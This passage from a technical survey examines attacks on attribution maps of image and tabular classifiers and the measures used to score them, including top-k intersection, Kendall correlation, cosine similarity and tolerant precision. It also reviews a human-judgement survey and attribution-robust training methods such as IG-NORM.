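Gu, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping*, change this last step. They keep the same loss for the search but return the input whose map shares the fewest top-k pixels with the original map. They needed this rule because they compare the attack with a certificate that no pixel leaves the top-k set. Among the same candidates, their rule never gives a higher intersection than the original rule. It adds little computation, since the program only has to rank the scores at each step.

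One demonstration of the attack used a photograph of a "no entry" sign, with k = 15 and 300 steps. All 15 of the original top pixels stayed in the top 15 at a budget of 0.0009, 14 stayed at 0.002 and 3 stayed at 0.07. These pixels are positions in a class activation map (CAM), a coarse map that sums the outputs of the network's last convolutional layer, weighted by their contribution to the class score.

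The new rule improves the choice among inputs but not the search that finds them. The search may even be less efficient in this version, because Gu and colleagues define the loss on raw CAM values, which in their setup add up to the pre-softmax class score. A perturbation that lowers every value by 10 percent therefore lowers the loss without changing any rank. Normalisation was meant to prevent this. Their printed algorithm also leaves out the check that the label is unchanged.

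Choosing the input by top-k intersection is a fair test of only that measure. The input with the lowest intersection may not have the lowest rank correlation, so a study that reports both should select a separate input for each.

Averaging over repeated attacks can similarly hide the worst case. In *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, Wang and Kong (2022) attacked each image five times and reported the mean, whereas an attacker would keep the most damaging of the five.

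### The overlap expected by chance

If an attack scrambled a map completely, each of the original top k features would still have a probability of k/d of landing in the new top-k set, where d is the number of features, so the expected top-k intersection would also be k/d. This gives the chance levels of 2 percent for ImageNet and 10 percent for CIFAR-10 mentioned earlier. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image, the chance level is 13 percent when k is 100.

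A reported intersection s can be rescaled so that chance gives 0 and a perfect match gives 1:

$$\frac{s - k/d}{1 - k/d}$$

The result can be negative, because an attack aims to empty the set and not merely to shuffle the ranking.

Interpreting a top-k intersection requires knowing both k and d. *Framework for Attributional Robustness* (Ivankay et al., 2020) gives an example in which an ordinarily trained network has a top-300 intersection of 0.12. That would be well below the chance level of 0.29 for a 32 by 32 image, but about 20 times the chance level of 0.006 for a 224 by 224 image.

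### Settings across studies

The table compares settings for the top-k attack, including those in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian, 2020). The table converts all budgets to a scale of 255 levels. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, GTSRB contains traffic signs, and Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale images of clothing.

| Study | Data | k | Pixels | Chance overlap | Budget | Steps |
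|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | ImageNet | 1,000 | 50,176 | 2.0% | 8 | 300 |
| Wang and colleagues | ImageNet | 1,000 | 50,176 | 2.0% | 2 to 16 | 50 |
| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 1,024 | 2.0% | 2 to 16 | 50 |
| Singh and colleagues | CIFAR-10, SVHN, GTSRB | 100 | 1,024 | 9.8% | 8 | 50 |
| Singh and colleagues | Flowers | 1,000 | 16,384 | 6.1% | 8 | 100 |
| Sarkar and colleagues | Flowers | 1,000 | 16,384 | 6.1% | 8 | 100 |
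| Sarkar and colleagues | GTSRB | 100 | 1,024 | 9.8% | 8 | 50 |
| Sarkar and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | 100 | 784 | 12.8% | 25.5 | 100 |
| Sarkar and colleagues | MNIST | 200 | 784 | 25.5% | 76.5 | 100 |
| Wang and Kong | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 100 | 784 | 12.8% | 76.5 | 200 |
| Wang and Kong | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 1,024 | see below | 8 | 200 |

The k in the last row can't be a number of pixels. Two sets of 1,000 pixels drawn from 1,024 must share at least 976, so their overlap can't fall below 97.6 percent, yet Wang and Kong report values between 47 and 80 percent. Either they ranked the 3,072 separate colour values or the printed k is a mistake. If they ranked colour values, the overlap expected by chance is 33 percent, and the 47 percent they report for an ordinarily trained network becomes about 21 percent after correction for chance.

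The same ambiguity affects other studies of colour images, though less severely. For k = 100 on CIFAR-10, chance overlap is 9.8 percent if the features are pixels and 3.3 percent if they are colour values. Ranking pixels also requires combining three colour scores into one, for example by adding their absolute values, and the ranking can depend on the method used.

On MNIST, Sarkar and colleagues report a top-k intersection of 47 percent for an ordinarily trained network, while Wang and Kong report 32 percent. Both studies used the same budget, but Sarkar and colleagues used k = 200 and Wang and Kong used k = 100. Correcting for chance gives 28 and 22 percent, which removes more than half of the gap. The rest could come from differences in the networks or the number of steps, or because Sarkar and colleagues report medians and Wang and Kong report means.

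Even the corrected MNIST values need caution, because the formula assumes that any pixel can enter the top-k set. Sarkar and colleagues used IG with a black baseline, which gives every black pixel an attribution of zero. If a digit has fewer than 200 non-black pixels, its original top-200 set has to include some of these tied black pixels, and which ones it includes depends on the sorting program.

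Both studies used k = 100 on Fashion-MNIST, but their results still differ. Wang and Kong allowed a budget three times as large and twice as many steps, yet their ordinarily trained network kept slightly more of its top pixels (43 percent against 39). Its Kendall correlation, however, was much lower, at 0.19 against 0.46. These differences can't all be due to the strength of the attack.

The choice of network alone can greatly change the top-k intersection. On the flower dataset, Sarkar and colleagues report an intersection of 8 percent, barely above chance, for a small, ordinarily trained residual network. For a much wider one, they list 38 percent, the same value that Singh and colleagues had reported with the same k, budget and number of steps. Absolute scores are therefore best compared within a single study that keeps the network, the attack and the averaging method fixed.

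### The attacker's k and the evaluator's k

The number k sets both how many top features the attacker tries to lower and how many the evaluator counts when scoring the result. Singh and colleagues state these two values separately but set them equal, at 1,000 for the flower images and 100 for the other datasets. They don't have to match, since a clinician may look at only the ten brightest pixels of a map, whatever k the attacker used.

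In the earlier toy example with scores of 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, swapping the first and third scores doesn't change the loss of an attacker who uses k = 3, because the total over the first three features is still 0.85. The search could pass over this perturbation even though it does the greatest possible damage for k = 1.

Any attack that keeps the label gives an upper bound on the worst-case intersection at every k where it is evaluated. But the search was designed for only one k, and the worst case at other values may be much lower. A curve of intersection against k from a single attack therefore probably overstates stability at those other values. Running a separate attack for each k would give a fairer curve.

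The attacker's k also affects how the search can improve the loss. Normalised scores sum to one, so if k equals the number of features, d, the loss is constant and its gradient is zero. When k is close to d, the attacker can improve the loss only by shifting importance to the few features outside the top-k set.

### Studies that name Kendall correlation as the objective

Singh and colleagues say they ran the top-k variant of the attack with Kendall correlation as the dissimilarity function. Sarkar and colleagues describe their objective as Kendall correlation computed on the top-k pixels, and cite Ghorbani and colleagues for it. But none of the three objectives in the original algorithm is a Kendall correlation, and Ghorbani and colleagues scored their results with Spearman's rank correlation.

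Taken literally, the description can't work with a gradient-based search. For a map A before the attack and A′ after it, Kendall correlation is

$$\tau = \frac{2}{d(d-1)}\sum_{i<j} \mathrm{sign}(A_i - A_j)\,\mathrm{sign}(A'_i - A'_j)$$

A small change in A′ leaves every sign the same unless two scores are tied. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the signed step doesn't change the input. Softplus doesn't help, because the ranking, not the network, makes the gradient zero. Maximising a correlation would also make the maps more alike, so the attacker would at least have to negate it.

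Singh and colleagues list a value of k for the attack, which a Kendall correlation over the whole map wouldn't need. Sarkar and colleagues say in their appendix that they used the top-k attack on all four datasets, and they give k, the budget and the step size for each. So both groups probably lowered the usual sum of top-k scores and used Kendall correlation to evaluate the result. They may also have used it to choose among the inputs the attack visited, which doesn't require a gradient. Singh and colleagues released their code, so the line that computes the gradient would show which objective they used in their experiments.

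Wang and Kong use similarly loose wording when they call top-k intersection the dissimilarity function of their attack. Like Kendall correlation, top-k intersection is not differentiable, so anyone repeating these experiments from the text alone would have to guess the loss.

### Cosine similarity as a substitute for Kendall correlation

Kendall correlation has no useful gradient, so Wang and Kong look for a smooth quantity that changes with it. They reject the sum of absolute differences between maps. In one of their examples, three altered IG maps are all 0.7 away from the original but have very different Kendall correlations with it. Cosine similarity followed the differences in Kendall correlation more closely.

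They also reject Pearson correlation, which is the cosine similarity after subtracting each map's mean. The correlation becomes unstable when the scores are nearly equal. For example, the maps (1.00, 1.00, 1.01) and (1.01, 1.00, 1.00) have a cosine similarity of 0.99997 but a Pearson correlation of −0.5. This instability matters only if the spread of the scores is small compared with the change in them, so it is less of a concern for maps in which a few pixels score much higher than the rest.

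Their theorem compares two altered maps, X and X′, with an original map Y. Under certain assumptions,

$$\cos(X,Y) \ge \cos(X',Y) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}[\tau(X,Y)] \ge \mathbb{E}[\tau(X',Y)]$$

The assumptions do much of the work:

- No score in X or X′ is negative, and Y is random with positive scores. Maps of absolute values roughly fit this.
- A chain of small changes leads from X to X′. Each change either exchanges two scores or multiplies one score by a number between 0 and 1.
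- The cosine similarity with Y never rises along the chain.
- The expectation is over the random maps Y that meet this condition on the cosine.

The proof treats the two kinds of change separately. Exchanging two scores of X doesn't change its length, so if the cosine falls, the dot product with Y must have fallen. This happens only if X and Y ranked the two features in the same order before the exchange, so they disagree afterwards. A third feature whose score in X lies between the two can't offset this. It forms a pair with each of them, and either X and Y agreed on both pairs and now disagree on both, or they agreed on one and now agree only on the other. An exchange that lowers the cosine therefore lowers Kendall correlation every time, not just on average.

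Shrinking a score gives a weaker result. When a score drops just below the next one, only one pair of features changes order in X. Because the cosine falls, the probability that this pair now disagrees with Y is at least one half. The proof assumes that, ignoring the cosine, either feature is equally likely to have the higher score in Y. That would be true if all the scores came independently from the same distribution, but in an image map the important pixels tend to cluster on an object.

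In simulations with up to ten features, Wang and Kong found a suitable chain at least 80 percent of the time, but they don't prove that one always exists. They argue that one is plausible for images because the number of possible chains grows quickly with the number of features. They also compared a fixed vector of 10,000 entries with 1,000 random ones and found that the two measures rose together.

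For individual maps, the two measures can disagree badly. Take the original map (0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01) and two altered versions:

| Altered map | Cosine similarity | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04) | 0.999 | −0.2 |
| (0.04, 0.90, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01) | 0.09 | 0.8 |

Cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest score, while Kendall correlation counts every pair of features equally, including pairs that hardly matter. An attacker who minimises cosine similarity would choose the second map, and an evaluator using Kendall correlation would conclude that the attack had mostly failed. But the second map is more damaging for a user who looks at the top feature.

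Wang and Kong developed the substitute mainly for training networks with stable maps. They defined the matching attack, which searches for the input whose IG map has the lowest cosine similarity to the original map. To save computation, however, they trained on perturbations built to fool the classifier. They tested the trained networks with the top-k attack. Later work, including *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst Case Attribution Deviations* (Wang, 2023), also uses cosine similarity to limit how far a map can change.

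### Directional objectives

Mehrpanah and colleagues also used their 2026 measure, 2 sin(α/2) minus a small output penalty, as the attacker's objective. They measured direction because software usually normalises a map before displaying it, and because they consider changes in direction closer to changes in meaning.

The first term is closely related to cosine similarity:

$$2\sin(\alpha/2) = \sqrt{2(1 - \cos\alpha)}$$

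Without the penalty, the two objectives rank all perturbations in the same order because one is an increasing function of the other. An attack that uses only the sign of the gradient therefore takes the same steps with either objective. With the penalty, their results can differ because the balance between changing the map and preserving the output depends on the scale of the map term. Like the mass-center attack, both need a small initial perturbation, because the angle starts at zero, where the gradient gives no direction.

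A directional objective makes the attacker's loss match the goal, provided that the evaluator also reports the angle. The attacker doesn't need to choose k, and a feature that has already lost its importance contributes little to any further change. But the angle alone doesn't show how many of the original top 1,000 pixels remain in the top 1,000.

The measured change also depends on whether the signs of the scores are kept. If an attack changes the raw scores from (3, 1) to (3, −1), the map turns by 37 degrees and the directional distance is 0.63. Ghorbani and colleagues take absolute values first, so by their definition the map hasn't changed. A user who sees only the strength of each feature wouldn't notice the attack, but one who wants to know whether the second feature counted for or against the class would get the opposite answer.

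## Studies of the measures used to score an attack, including human judgement

The two-feature attack described earlier changed the simple gradient map from (0.513, 0.487) to (0.487, 0.513). The table shows how this change scores under the usual measures.

| Measure | Identical maps | After the attack | Largest possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 intersection | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Spearman or Kendall correlation | 1 | −1 | −1 |
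| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.999 | 0 |
| Euclidean distance | 0 | 0.036 | 1.41 |
| Displacement of the center of mass | 0 | 0.026 positions | 1 position |

The attack did the most damage possible as measured by top-1 intersection and rank correlation, but it moved the map less than 3 percent of the way to the worst case on the other three measures. It reverses the answer for someone who reads only the name of the top feature, such as a borrower who wants the main reason for a refusal, but the change would not be visible in a picture of the two scores.

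Wang and Kong's theorem linking cosine similarity to Kendall correlation holds only on average, so it doesn't rule out such a mismatch.

One safeguard is to report several measures together. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024), for example, reports top-k intersection, Kendall correlation and cosine similarity. Readers still need the formulas, because the same name can refer to different quantities. The Kendall formula printed in that paper counts a pair of features only if the one listed first has the higher score in both maps. Two identical maps whose scores rise from the first feature to the last would therefore get 0 instead of 1.

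Other recent studies use one or two measures. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) compares a network's maps before and after its weights are stored with fewer bits. It uses structural similarity and a second measure, which divides the overlap between the two sets of top 20 percent pixels by the size of their union. A top-k intersection of s gives a ratio of s/(2 − s), so 0.5 becomes 0.33. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of IG, divides the Euclidean distance between maps of length one by the size of the perturbation. It tries ten random perturbations and keeps the largest value.

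### Tolerating shifts of a few pixels

If the top-k pixels of an attribution map form a vertical line one pixel wide, and a perturbation moves the line one pixel to the right, the top-k intersection drops from 1 to 0, though a viewer would hardly notice the change. Kamath and colleagues argue that such small shifts account for much of the reported fragility of attribution maps and make random noise look like a strong attack.

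Their clearest example is IG on Fashion-MNIST, where random-sign noise lowered the average top-100 intersection to 54 percent, compared with 56 percent for the mass-center attack. On MNIST, adding one fixed noise pattern to every image lowered it to 59 percent, about as much as the mass-center attack did. However, the fixed pattern was weaker than fresh noise on traffic signs and flowers, and the top-k attack did more damage than noise on every dataset in their tables. Noise therefore rivals an attack only in some cases.

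Their alternative measures give credit for near misses. Let S be the original top-k set and T the top-k set after the perturbation. Let N_w(S) be the set of all pixels that lie within w rows and w columns of a pixel in S. It is the union of square windows with sides of 2w + 1 pixels. The two tolerant measures are

$$\mathrm{precision}_w = \frac{|S \cap N_w(T)|}{k}, \qquad \mathrm{recall}_w = \frac{|T \cap N_w(S)|}{k}$$

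Precision is the share of the original top pixels that have a new top pixel nearby, and recall is the share of the new top pixels that have an original one nearby. With w = 0, both equal the top-k intersection, and neither can fall as w grows. Precision and recall can differ widely. If the original top pixels cover a whole flower and the new ones cluster on one petal, recall is high and precision is low.

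Before computing rank correlations, Kamath and colleagues replace each score with the average over its window. They prove that averaging never increases the Euclidean distance between two maps, so upper bounds on changes in the simple gradient still apply to the averaged maps.

### Spreading out the top pixels

The top 1,000 pixels are often concentrated in a small part of the image, even when the object has several important parts. Kamath and colleagues suspect that this makes a map easier to attack, so they also select a diverse top-k set. They pick the pixel with the highest score, exclude all pixels in a window around it, and repeat until they have k pixels.

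This procedure does not always find the spaced-out set with the highest total score, although they say it does. If it must choose two non-adjacent pixels from a row of five with scores 2, 3, 2, 0 and 0, it picks the 3 and then a 0, for a total of 3. The two pixels with a score of 2 would give 4. The measure is still well defined, because it uses whatever set the procedure returns.

For one flower photograph, the top-1,000 intersection was 0.14 after the top-k attack on integrated gradients (IG). Combining tolerance with diversity raised the score to 0.95. The table shows the recall version for this image.

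| Pixels compared | Exact positions | 3 × 3 windows | 5 × 5 windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary top 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Diverse top 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

Tolerance alone leaves the score at 0.40, so most of the increase depends on spreading out the pixels as well. Part of the increase is due to chance. The flower images have 16,384 pixels, and the 5 × 5 windows around 1,000 randomly scattered pixels would cover about 79 percent of such an image. An unrelated new set would therefore score about 0.79, compared with 0.06 if positions had to match exactly. The score of 0.87 with 3 × 3 windows is better evidence that the two diverse sets are close together, because 1,000 such windows can cover at most 55 percent of the image.

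Diversity also changes which pixels count as important. If no two chosen pixels may touch, 1,000 of them must spread over about a quarter of the image, so the set may include low-scoring pixels that a user would ignore.

### Telling an attack from noise

A good measure should score a harmless disturbance differently from a damaging one. The table shows average results from Kamath and colleagues for IG on networks with standard training. The windows are 7 × 7 for ImageNet, 5 × 5 for flowers and 3 × 3 for the other two datasets.

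| Data | Measure | Top-k attack | Mass-center attack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Top-k intersection | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| | Tolerant precision | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| | Tolerant precision, diverse pixels | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Flowers | Top-k intersection | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| | Tolerant precision | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| | Tolerant precision, diverse pixels | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
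| Fashion-MNIST | Top-k intersection | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| | Tolerant precision | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| | Tolerant precision, diverse pixels | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| MNIST | Top-k intersection | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| | Tolerant precision | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| | Tolerant precision, diverse pixels | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

On ImageNet, counting nearby pixels as matches separates noise from the attacks more clearly than requiring exact positions. After noise, 85 percent of the original top pixels still have a new top pixel within three rows and columns, compared with at most 32 percent after the attacks. This supports the complaint about noise and shows that the attacks move importance further than a few pixels.

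On flowers, the diverse measure gives scores between 0.94 and 0.98 to both attacks and to noise. These scores could hardly have been low, so they don't show that the attacks were harmless. The high scores for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST have the same weakness to a lesser degree, because the 3 × 3 windows around 100 random pixels would cover about 71 percent of a 28 × 28 image.

Switching from precision to recall can also reverse the ranking of the attacks. On ImageNet, the mass-center attack is stronger by tolerant precision (0.21 against 0.32), but the top-k attack is stronger by tolerant recall (0.28 against 0.40).

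### Random noise on ResNet-50

Kamath and colleagues also added random-sign noise to about 500 ImageNet images and compared six attribution methods on a ResNet-50. GradSHAP averages gradients between the input and randomly chosen baselines. The tolerant columns show recall with 7 × 7 windows.

| Attribution method | Top-1,000 intersection | Tolerant recall | Tolerant recall, diverse pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
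| Simple gradient | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Gradient × input | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| IG | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| GradSHAP | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

IG kept 26 percent of its top pixels and the simple gradient kept 38 percent. This seems to conflict with the finding by Ghorbani and colleagues that IG was the hardest method to attack. But random noise shows the effect of a typical perturbation, while an attack looks for the worst one. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the raw scores with respect to the input, with singular values s_i. To first order, the squared change in the map satisfies

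$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\delta\|_2^2 = \epsilon^2 \sum_i s_i^2 \;\;\text{for random signs}, \qquad \|J\delta\|_2^2 \le \epsilon^2 d\,\max_i s_i^2 \;\;\text{for any attack}$$

The effect of noise on an explanation depends on all the singular values together, while the most an attack can change it depends on the largest one. So explanations from a method that is moderately sensitive in many directions can change more under noise, but less under attack, than those from a method that is very sensitive in one direction.

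The two studies also used different networks, ResNet-50 and SqueezeNet, so the difference between noise and attack may not be the whole explanation. On smaller networks, IG was more stable than the simple gradient under noise too. IG kept 70 percent of its top pixels on MNIST and 63 percent on Fashion-MNIST, while the simple gradient kept 65 percent and 52 percent.

The order of the methods on ResNet-50 also depends on the measure. The simple gradient is still ahead of IG under tolerant recall, but falls slightly behind with diverse pixels. Mehrpanah and colleagues measured the angle between maps and found that random perturbations changed IG less than gradient × input on a ResNet-50, whereas here IG kept fewer of its top pixels.

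Kiourti and colleagues share the complaint that existing measures react to random changes. Their alternative is the average Euclidean distance between the original map and the maps of inputs that count as similar under their stricter definition:

$$\mathrm{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\,\|g(x) - g(\tilde x)\|_2, \qquad |F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde x)| \le \delta, \quad \|\tilde x - x\|_2 \le \rho$$

Here g is the attribution map and F_y is the pre-softmax score of the predicted class. A separate image generator is trained for each original image to find such inputs. The measure is an average instead of a worst case, and Euclidean distance can miss a change in the top features.

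### Attacking the tolerant measure directly

The top-k attack might do poorly on a tolerant measure because it was built for a different goal. To test this, Kamath and colleagues rewrote the attack to lower tolerant precision with 3 × 3 windows, and ran it on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and flowers. The new attack did less damage than the original, both by top-k intersection and by the tolerant measure. They conclude that attacking such measures is not straightforward and may require fundamentally different ideas.

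This result suggests that the new attack searched poorly, not that the maps are robust. The original attack had already found perturbations with lower tolerant precision, and the new attack missed them. One possible reason is that tolerant precision, like top-k intersection, is a count and so has no useful gradient. Kamath and colleagues don't specify what smooth quantity their search followed.

A natural candidate is the total score in the neighbourhood of the original top pixels:

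$$D(x') = -\sum_{i \in N_w(S)} I(x')_i$$

If every new top pixel fell outside this region, tolerant precision and recall would both be zero. An attacker would find this hard to achieve when the windows cover most of the image, because few pixels lie outside them. It should be easier when the original top pixels are close together. The mass-center attack, which moves importance across the image, reduced tolerant precision on ImageNet to 0.21, although it was not designed for that measure.

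### The survey

To find out which measure agrees better with human judgement, Kamath and colleagues showed people a flower photograph and two IG maps. In the comparisons they report, one map came from the original image and the other from a version altered by noise or by the attack. Participants didn't know which was which. The question was whether both maps explained the image well, with five possible answers:

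1. Both are similar and explain the image well.
2. Both explain the image well, but they are dissimilar.
3. Only map A explains the image well, and B is different.
4. Only map B explains the image well, and A is different.
5. Neither map explains the image well.

In the sample question, A was the original map and B the altered one. The researchers counted answers 1, 2 and 4 as agreement with the tolerant measure, counted only answer 3 as agreement with top-k intersection, and left out answer 5. The main text reports 70.37 percent agreement with the tolerant measure and 29.63 percent with top-k intersection, which is one of three results in the appendix.

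| Alteration | Counted for the tolerant measure | Counted for top-k intersection | Top-1,000 intersection | Tolerant precision, 7 × 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k attack | 70% | 30% | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Top-k attack | 81% | 19% | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Random noise | 94% | 6% | 0.36 | 0.80 |

The coding of the answers strongly favours the new measure. Someone who picked at random among the first four answers would agree with the tolerant measure 75 percent of the time, more than the 70 percent in the headline result. Answers 2 and 4 also state that the maps are different, yet they count in favour of a measure that rated the maps as similar. For one question with a tolerant precision of 0.88, more than half of the people counted as agreeing with the measure had preferred the altered map, and so had said that the original map was different.

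Only answer 1 means that the maps look alike, and the paper doesn't report how many people chose it or how many took part. The percentages match 19 of 27, 22 of 27 and 29 of 31 responses, but multiples of these could also fit. With 27 responses, the uncertainty around 70 percent would run from about 52 to 84 percent.

The pair of maps with a tolerant precision of 0.93 received less agreement than the pair with 0.52, the opposite of what we would expect if tolerant precision matched what people see. The result for noise is more convincing because, if there were 31 responses, random answers would produce at least 29 in the favoured category less than 1 percent of the time.

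Answers 1, 2 and 4 all mean that the respondent thought the altered map explained the image well. The survey is therefore better evidence that attacked maps still look plausible than that they look unchanged. This may be bad news for users, because a plausible but different map gives no warning of an attack.

A more direct survey would ask people to rate the similarity of many pairs of maps, then check which measure best predicts the ratings. Ghorbani and colleagues also had no such ratings to support their remark that displacement of the center of mass best matched perceived change. Their remark is consistent with one part of the argument for tolerance, that a shift across the image matters more than a shift to the next pixel.

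### Evidence from eye-tracking research

Researchers who predict where people look in an image also call their predictions saliency maps. *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments* (2018) compared ten measures with crowdsourced judgements on pairs of these maps. The best measure agreed with people 72.8 percent of the time and the worst 42.9 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent.

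*What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) describes another crowdsourced experiment, in which people responded mainly to the most salient locations, their compactness and the number of salient regions. Their judgements were closest to measures such as the correlation between maps. The earth mover's distance, which is the least total work needed to move the importance in one map to where it lies in the other, was among the measures furthest from their judgements. This result fits poorly with the remark about the center of mass, since both quantities grow with the distance that importance travels.

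These findings may not apply to attribution maps. Gaze maps usually consist of a few smooth patches, while gradient maps are often speckled. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which does study attribution maps, used several similarity measures and cautioned that quantifying human visual perception was still an open research area.

### Close maps with different top features

Kamath and colleagues worry that measures exaggerate small changes, but *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a measure that understates important ones. It shows two altered versions of a map for a table of personal data. The version closer to the original in Euclidean distance kept only two of the top three features, while the other kept all three.

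| Feature | Original score | Closer map | More distant map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Income | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Education | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Spouse | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Race | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Age | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Distance from the original** | | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| **Top-3 intersection** | | 67% | 100% |

In the closer map, Spouse replaces Income in the top three. The gap is larger in an image example, where the closer map keeps 36 percent of the top 50 pixels and the more distant one keeps 92 percent. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, explains that Euclidean distance weights changes in all features equally, whereas people look at only the top few.

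The two distances in the table's example are almost equal, and part of the more distant map's change is a drop in its overall scale. If each map is divided by its sum, as Ghorbani and colleagues do, the distances become 0.18 for the map that lost a top feature and 0.15 for the map that kept all three, so the mismatch disappears. Normalisation doesn't solve the general problem, though, because in the two-feature example both maps already sum to one, and the top feature changed at a distance of only 0.036.

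The choice also affects attacks. Chen and colleagues ran one attack that increased the Euclidean distance between maps and another that lowered the gaps between top-k features and the rest. For n features, numbered by their original rank, the second attack minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{n}(I_i - I_j) = (n-k)\sum_{i=1}^{k} I_i - k\sum_{j=k+1}^{n} I_j$$

If the scores sum to one, this equals n times the total score of the original top-k set, minus k. The attack then has the same objective as the top-k attack. Chen and colleagues used unnormalised gradients, so the two objectives differ in their experiments.

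For ordinarily trained networks on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending with 16 features, the distance attack left 99.7 percent of the top eight features in place and the ranking attack left 84.2 percent. On a dataset of brain networks with 6,555 features, the two attacks left 81 and 46 percent of the top 50 in place. A researcher who used only the distance attack would have badly overestimated how stable the top features were. The two attacks gave nearly the same results on census data (87.7 and 87.6 percent) and on CIFAR-10 (68 and 67 percent). Chen and colleagues then trained networks to keep their top features in place.

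### Where tolerance makes sense

Tolerating small shifts is reasonable when neighbouring features mean nearly the same thing to the user. Two adjacent pixels in a photograph of a flower usually belong to the same petal, so users would not act differently if the map highlighted one instead of the other. The acceptable shift depends on the size of the details that matter. A two-pixel shift is less than 2 percent of the width of a flower image, but it could move the highlight off the stroke of a small handwritten digit or off a tiny lesion in a scan.

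The columns of a table have no such geometry. In the example above, Spouse is next to Education, which was in the original top three. With a tolerance of one column, recall would be 100 percent, as if nothing had changed. Reordering the columns as Savings, Education, Income, Race, Age and Spouse would lower recall to 67 percent without changing the data, the model or the scores. One could treat correlated features as neighbours instead, but a user may need to tell those features apart. For example, a lender may be allowed to consider income but not a characteristic correlated with it.

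Text has a closer counterpart to pixel tolerance, because words can have similar meanings. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks on LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to altered copies of the input. In one description of symptoms, the attack replaced "vomit" with "puked" and "lot" with "lots". The similarity between the old and new lists of important words ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, depending on the measure used.

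In the study, an attack counts as successful when the similarity falls below a threshold. At a threshold of 50 percent, between 2 and 100 percent of attacks on the symptom descriptions succeeded, depending on which of nine measures guided and scored the attack. The measure with 100 percent success is called Kendall's tau, but its printed formula counts the positions at which the two lists have different words, instead of the pairs of words that change order. Moving the last of six words to the front changes the word at all six positions but the order of only 5 of the 15 pairs.

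Burger and colleagues then gave partial credit when the new list contained a synonym of the original word. This lowered the success rate at the same threshold from 98 to 8 percent for the Jaccard index, which is the number of words that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Most of those attacks had succeeded only because the index counts a synonym as a completely different word.

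Burger and colleagues rescored existing attacks rather than running new ones designed for the new measure, so the lower rate doesn't show how well an attacker could do against it. They also estimated synonymity from word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent how words are used, which can score unrelated words as partly synonymous. As with pixels, the result depends on whether the tolerance matches what the user would consider the same explanation.

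## Experiments on defended models and certified limits on attacks

Testing a defence can also show what makes an attack work. If training a network to have a smoother gradient makes its maps harder to change, the attack probably relied on sharp changes in the gradient. This inference depends on how strong the tested attack is, because a defence can stop an attack from finding inputs that change the map even when such inputs still exist.

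### Penalising attributions of the loss

In *Robust Attribution Regularization*, Chen and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training loss ℓ. For each training image x with label y, they search for the nearby image x′ with the largest attributions, and train the network to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(x,y) + \lambda \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')\|_1\right]$$

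Here IG attributes the loss instead of the class score, with the original image as the baseline and x′ as the input. Because IG satisfies completeness, the attributions add up to the change in loss between the two images. The penalty sums their absolute values so that attributions of 5 and −5 don't cancel. With a plain sum and λ = 1, the objective would reduce to ordinary adversarial training, which trains the network on the nearby images that raise its loss the most.

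This version is called IG-NORM. A second version, IG-SUM-NORM, replaces the loss on the original image with the loss on the perturbed one and keeps the penalty.

Neither version compares the user's map before and after a perturbation. The penalty is at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the average gradient between x and x′, so the network can lower it by becoming less sensitive to every feature. A linear model would still incur a penalty, even though its simple gradient map is perfectly stable.

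Chen and colleagues attacked the IG maps of the trained networks with the top-k attack. The table shows the average top-k intersection.

| Data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 47% | 63% | 71% | 72% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 39% | 46% | 59% | 72% |
| Traffic signs | 54% | 69% | 75% | 74% |
| Flowers | 8% | 56% | 65% | 66% |

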